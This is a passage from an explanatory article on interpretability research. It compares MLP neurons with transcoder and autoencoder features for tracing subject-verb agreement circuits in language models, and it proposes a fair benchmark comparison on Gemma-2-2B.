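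The same check is worth running on the tasks in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, whose Qwen3 transcoders appear to be the ones in the table. In graphs for the 14B model, 63 percent of the features in the middle third of the layers were neuron features, even more than in the late third. Some of the features that affect the choice between "a" and "an" or "is" and "are" may therefore be neurons, but nobody has compared them with neurons.

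### Cross-layer features

A cross-layer feature can contribute to many layers, while a neuron contributes only to the output of its own. In an appendix, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined how this affects the match in the two cross-layer transcoders from the table. For each feature they computed

cross-layer share = squared length of the decoders for later layers ÷ squared length of all its decoders

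A feature with a decoder of length 2 for its own layer and decoders of length 1 for four later layers has a share of 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5.

Features that wrote more to later layers had encoders that were less similar to any neuron, with a correlation between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. The later-layer share was generally above 0.8 for features unlike any neuron, and around 0.5 for a distinct group of neuron features in late layers.

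The researchers suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model, which would fit the finding that cross-layer transcoders can replace a chain of steps with direct links. But the correlation is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a cross-layer feature is supposed to combine what several layers do with the same information, so a good one might well not resemble any single neuron. Deciding between these explanations would require interventions on the original model, and the appendix reports none. For agreement, the most doubtful case would be an early "plural noun" feature that contributes directly to the layers where the model chooses the verb.

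### What transcoders still offer

Researchers usually give three reasons for using transcoders: readable features, exact edges and graphs that don't need paired sentences. Neurons have some of these advantages too.

To test how readable neurons and transcoder features are, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model texts that activate two different units and asked it which unit a new text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but clearly worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. Transcoders are also much better than neurons at representing specific two-word phrases. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, the best feature for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best of the model's neurons did so in almost none.

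A transcoder can also separate a neuron's meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", one active neuron responds to both "red" and "transparent", and another responds to colours in general. A transcoder feature that responds only to "red" is largely a combination of these two neurons. A feature for plural subjects could combine neurons in the same way, and would be easier to understand than the neuron that responds to both joined names and foreign plurals.

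RelP's contributions to a neuron also add up exactly while the frozen parts stay fixed. But in models with gated MLPs, only transcoders have connection weights that are the same in every sentence. In the half-rule example, the plural noun contributes 2.5 to the neuron. If the other sources add −0.5 to h instead of 1, h is 0.5 and the noun's contribution falls to (1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) ÷ 2 = 1.75, even though the noun is as active as before.

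Arora and colleagues repeated their search with single sentences, comparing each activation with zero instead of with its value in a partner sentence. Neurons again gave small, faithful circuits. Both methods still need the two verb forms for the graph to explain the choice between "are" and "is".

| | Autoencoder features | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need extra training | Yes | Yes | No |
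| Leave reconstruction errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed weights between MLP layers | No | Yes | Only without gating |
| Work without sentence pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tested on the agreement benchmark | Yes | No | Yes |

The absence of errors is an advantage only if a circuit can keep every neuron it needs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that graphs with 10 to 100 neurons per token had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than those from TopK transcoders. But when they replaced all the MLPs, the most active neurons, together with a small trained correction, matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did.

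### The comparison still needed

Gemma-2-2B would be a good model for a fair test, because public autoencoders, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders all exist for it. Arora and colleagues have already run the agreement benchmark on its neurons and on autoencoders of two widths, so the main work left is to add the two kinds of transcoder. For neurons, autoencoders and both kinds of transcoder, the test should use the same sentence pairs, rank nodes with the same frozen gradients, explain the same logit difference and keep attention running.

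The ablation should also be the same for all four. For a neuron, the researcher would set the activation to its average. For a transcoder feature, the researcher would multiply the feature's decoder vector by the feature's activation minus its average, then subtract the result from the real MLP output. For a cross-layer feature, the researcher would do this subtraction in every layer the feature contributes to.

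Circuits with the same number of nodes may still differ in complexity. One error node in Gemma-2-2B holds 2,304 numbers, and one cross-layer feature can have up to 26 decoder vectors. Researchers should therefore report each score with and without error nodes, at several circuit sizes such as 20, 100 and 500 nodes. They should also count how many layers each circuit changes.

Finally, the researcher should remove the most important nodes and edges in the original model and check whether the verb changes as the circuit predicts, including in sentences with attractors. There would be little reason to train a per-layer transcoder for agreement if its circuit needed as many nodes as the neuron circuit and most of its features matched single neurons. A transcoder would be useful if, for example, one "plural subject" feature correctly replaced ten neurons that each also respond to other things.
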